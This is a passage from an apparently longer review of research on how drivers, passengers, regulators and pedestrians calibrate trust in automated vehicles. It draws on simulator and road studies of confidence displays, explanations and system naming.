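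The researchers interpret this recovery as a sign that drivers keep adjusting to what the system can do. But the drivers had little reason to trust it fully again, because nobody had told them what caused the swerves or that anyone had fixed the fault. They drove for about 11 minutes after the second swerve without another one. By the rule of three, that rules out only swerves more frequent than about one every four minutes. If the swerves had come from a condition such as worn lane markings, the right response would have been to trust the car again on good markings and watch it closely on worn ones, which drivers could do only if they knew the condition.

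People's stated trust can also differ from their behavior. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) showed 42 students videos of an automated car that handled 95%, 80% or 70% of situations correctly. Before that, half of the students watched videos of ten successes and the other half watched ten failures. The students' trust ratings after each video followed the car's accuracy, whether they had first seen successes or failures.

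This result is weaker than it appears, because the average ratings could have differed between the three accuracy levels even if nobody had noticed how accurate the car was overall. The average rating was about 5.3 after the ten successes and 1.7 after the ten failures. If the students had given these same ratings to each later success and failure, the averages at the three levels would have been 5.1, 4.6 and 4.2.

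A better test came before each outcome, when the video paused and the students said whether they would take over. The car's accuracy had no significant effect on how often these decisions suited what the car then did. Students who had first seen ten successes decided correctly more often, but a habit of leaving the car in control would explain this, since most of the later videos also showed successes. All of the failures but only three of the successful scenarios occurred in bad weather, and Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the results.

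Higher trust can come with less attention. In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust in Human‐Vehicle* (2025), more reliable systems raised trust but lowered drivers' awareness of the situation. Drivers trusted the system more after a false alarm than after a missed hazard, but they were more aware and more successful at the task when the system missed a hazard.

### Telling drivers when the system is unsure

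A car can show its confidence while it drives, so drivers don't have to remember a list of weak conditions. *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong* (Lee and Pitts, January 2026) tested this with 20 drivers in a simulator, comparing displays that matched the system's real reliability with displays that did not. With matching displays, drivers made correct takeover decisions more often and trusted the system more. This is direct evidence of more accurate reliance, although the sample was small.

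An earlier experiment suggests that poorly matched notifications can delay drivers' responses. In *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications*, Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues (2016) notified 34 volunteers when an automated car was performing below its best but could still drive. Sometimes the car then drifted out of its lane. When the notifications perfectly matched the need to take over, fewer drivers responded late. When they matched poorly and drivers could not see why the car was drifting, drivers were least likely to take over before the drift began, and some responded later. The researchers discuss this as a "cry wolf" effect.

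On the road, a display would have the same problem with false alarms that run-time monitors have when bad conditions are rare. Drivers might learn to ignore it, even if it had worked well in a simulator where half of its warnings were correct.

Other displays show what the car perceives. In *Trust calibration through perceptual and predictive information of the external context* (2024), people's trust matched the risk of the situation only when a panel showed both what the car detected and what it predicted would happen next. *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) reports that sharing the vehicle's view of the situation made drivers switch off the automation less often without slowing their response when they had to take over. This saves effort if the drivers stopped making unnecessary interventions, but if they also stopped making necessary ones, they relied on the car more without judging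 better when to rely on it. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) found in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* that drivers relied more on a car whose voice assistant was reliable and explained itself, but this increase may also include times when they should have intervened.

Better judgment does not always lead to safer driving either. In a University of Waterloo thesis, Dikmen found that drivers adjusted their trust better when cues overlaid on the road showed what the car could sense, but the cues brought no major safety benefit.

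### Accurate information that misleads

Supporters of explanations argue that people can't adjust their trust to limits they don't know about. In their survey *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) argue that information about how a vehicle works helps people calibrate their trust, especially when the vehicle does something unexpected. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* cites work by McGuirl and Sarter in which continually updated confidence information improved both calibration and joint performance. Lee and Pitts's results support this view for cars.

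A road experiment supports the opposing view that explanations can persuade without informing. In the AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), Singer and Jenness trained 90 drivers to use a Cadillac with the Super Cruise assistance system. Half learned about the system as "AutonoDrive" from material that stressed its capabilities and convenience. The other half learned about it as "DriveAssist" from material that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions were accurate and included all the important safety information.

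The AutonoDrive group was more likely to believe the system could detect a construction worker standing in the road, although their training had told them it could not. On a highway drive of about 31 miles, they spent more time with their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. They were also more likely to take at least five seconds to respond when the system unexpectedly switched off. At the speed limit of 60 mph, a car travels about 134 metres in five seconds. Many of the false beliefs persisted after the drive, and some became stronger, probably because an ordinary highway trip seldom tests them.

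In this experiment, the group whose training emphasised the limits had more accurate beliefs, so telling people about limits can help. But the experiment also shows that including a limit in the instructions is not enough. A manufacturer could state every weak condition correctly and still leave drivers overconfident through the system's name and the emphasis of the text. The growing variety of automated functions and interfaces also makes it harder for drivers to know which functions their own car has (Mohammad et al., 2026).

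Explanations can also reduce trust for the wrong reason. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), passengers felt less safe when specific explanations revealed many perception errors than when they revealed few. Feeling less safe is appropriate if the errors affect the driving. But mistaking a van for a bus, one of the paper's examples, may not change the planned path, and passengers can't tell which errors affect the driving.

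The evidence is strongest for explanations that are specific to the situation, match the system's real reliability and leave drivers time to act. Drivers can check a specific warning against what the car does next. They can't check a general statement about the car's limits until they meet the condition it describes, when a mistake may be dangerous. Researchers have tested specific explanations mainly in simulators, on a few dozen people at a time, over hours rather than months, so it is uncertain whether the benefit would last through long stretches of uneventful driving.

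### Different people need different information

The Sense-Assess-eXplain project at the University of Oxford aimed to build vehicles that monitor their own performance and explain it to different people. Gadd, De Martini and colleagues (2020), in *Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX)*, describe a vehicle that enters heavy rain, detects that its cameras are locating it less accurately, switches to radar and slows down. The driver learns that the car has slowed because of the rain and the slippery road, while a developer or auditor learns that camera localisation became 5% worse and that the vehicle switched to radar. The paper presents a research plan and does not test these explanations on users.

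The driver's version is easy to understand, but it mentions only the road and not the car's declining ability to locate itself, which a driver who might have to take over needs to know about. The explanation also has to give the real cause. GPT-4o's mistaken claim that a slippery road had caused a planner's failure would sound as convincing to a driver as a correct explanation.

A safety driver, who supervises a vehicle and must take over when it fails, needs to know what each weak condition looks like, what the policy tends to do in it and how much time remains to take over. Critical states and recordings of failures are suitable for teaching this, especially if the driver also practises the takeovers. Warnings have to be noticeable, so NHTSA's questions about Tesla's quieter alert matter.

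A robotaxi passenger usually can't take over driving, but can decide whether to book the trip, whether to ask the vehicle to stop and how to get help. A passenger who learns that the vehicle makes left turns poorly in heavy rain can only decline the trip or accept the risk. The operator can suspend those turns, so telling passengers about the weakness is no substitute for restricting the service.

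Regulators need the failure rates, exposures and failed tests behind a safety case. After a crash they also need records of what the vehicle detected and why it acted. Omeiza and colleagues describe the "Molly problem", a thought experiment from the International Telecommunication Union in which an empty self-driving vehicle hits a girl crossing the road alone and nobody sees it. Investigators would need the vehicle's observations and the traffic rules it applied, in a form they could check against the recorded data. An explanation written to reassure passengers would be of little use to them.

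Pedestrians and cyclists never agreed to use the system and can't be trained before they encounter it. In *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), 26 people in virtual reality met automated cars that signalled that they would give way. The cars showed their confidence either on an external display or through their movement. Participants preferred the display and found it more effective. Showing higher confidence made them view the cars more positively.

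That response is appropriate only if the displayed confidence is accurate, and even an accurate figure may be a poor guide for a pedestrian. If cars showing 90% confidence give way nine times in ten, someone who steps out every time will be in front of a moving car once in ten crossings. A developer can use that figure to find the situations that need more work, but a pedestrian needs a car that either stops clearly or makes it obvious early that it will not.
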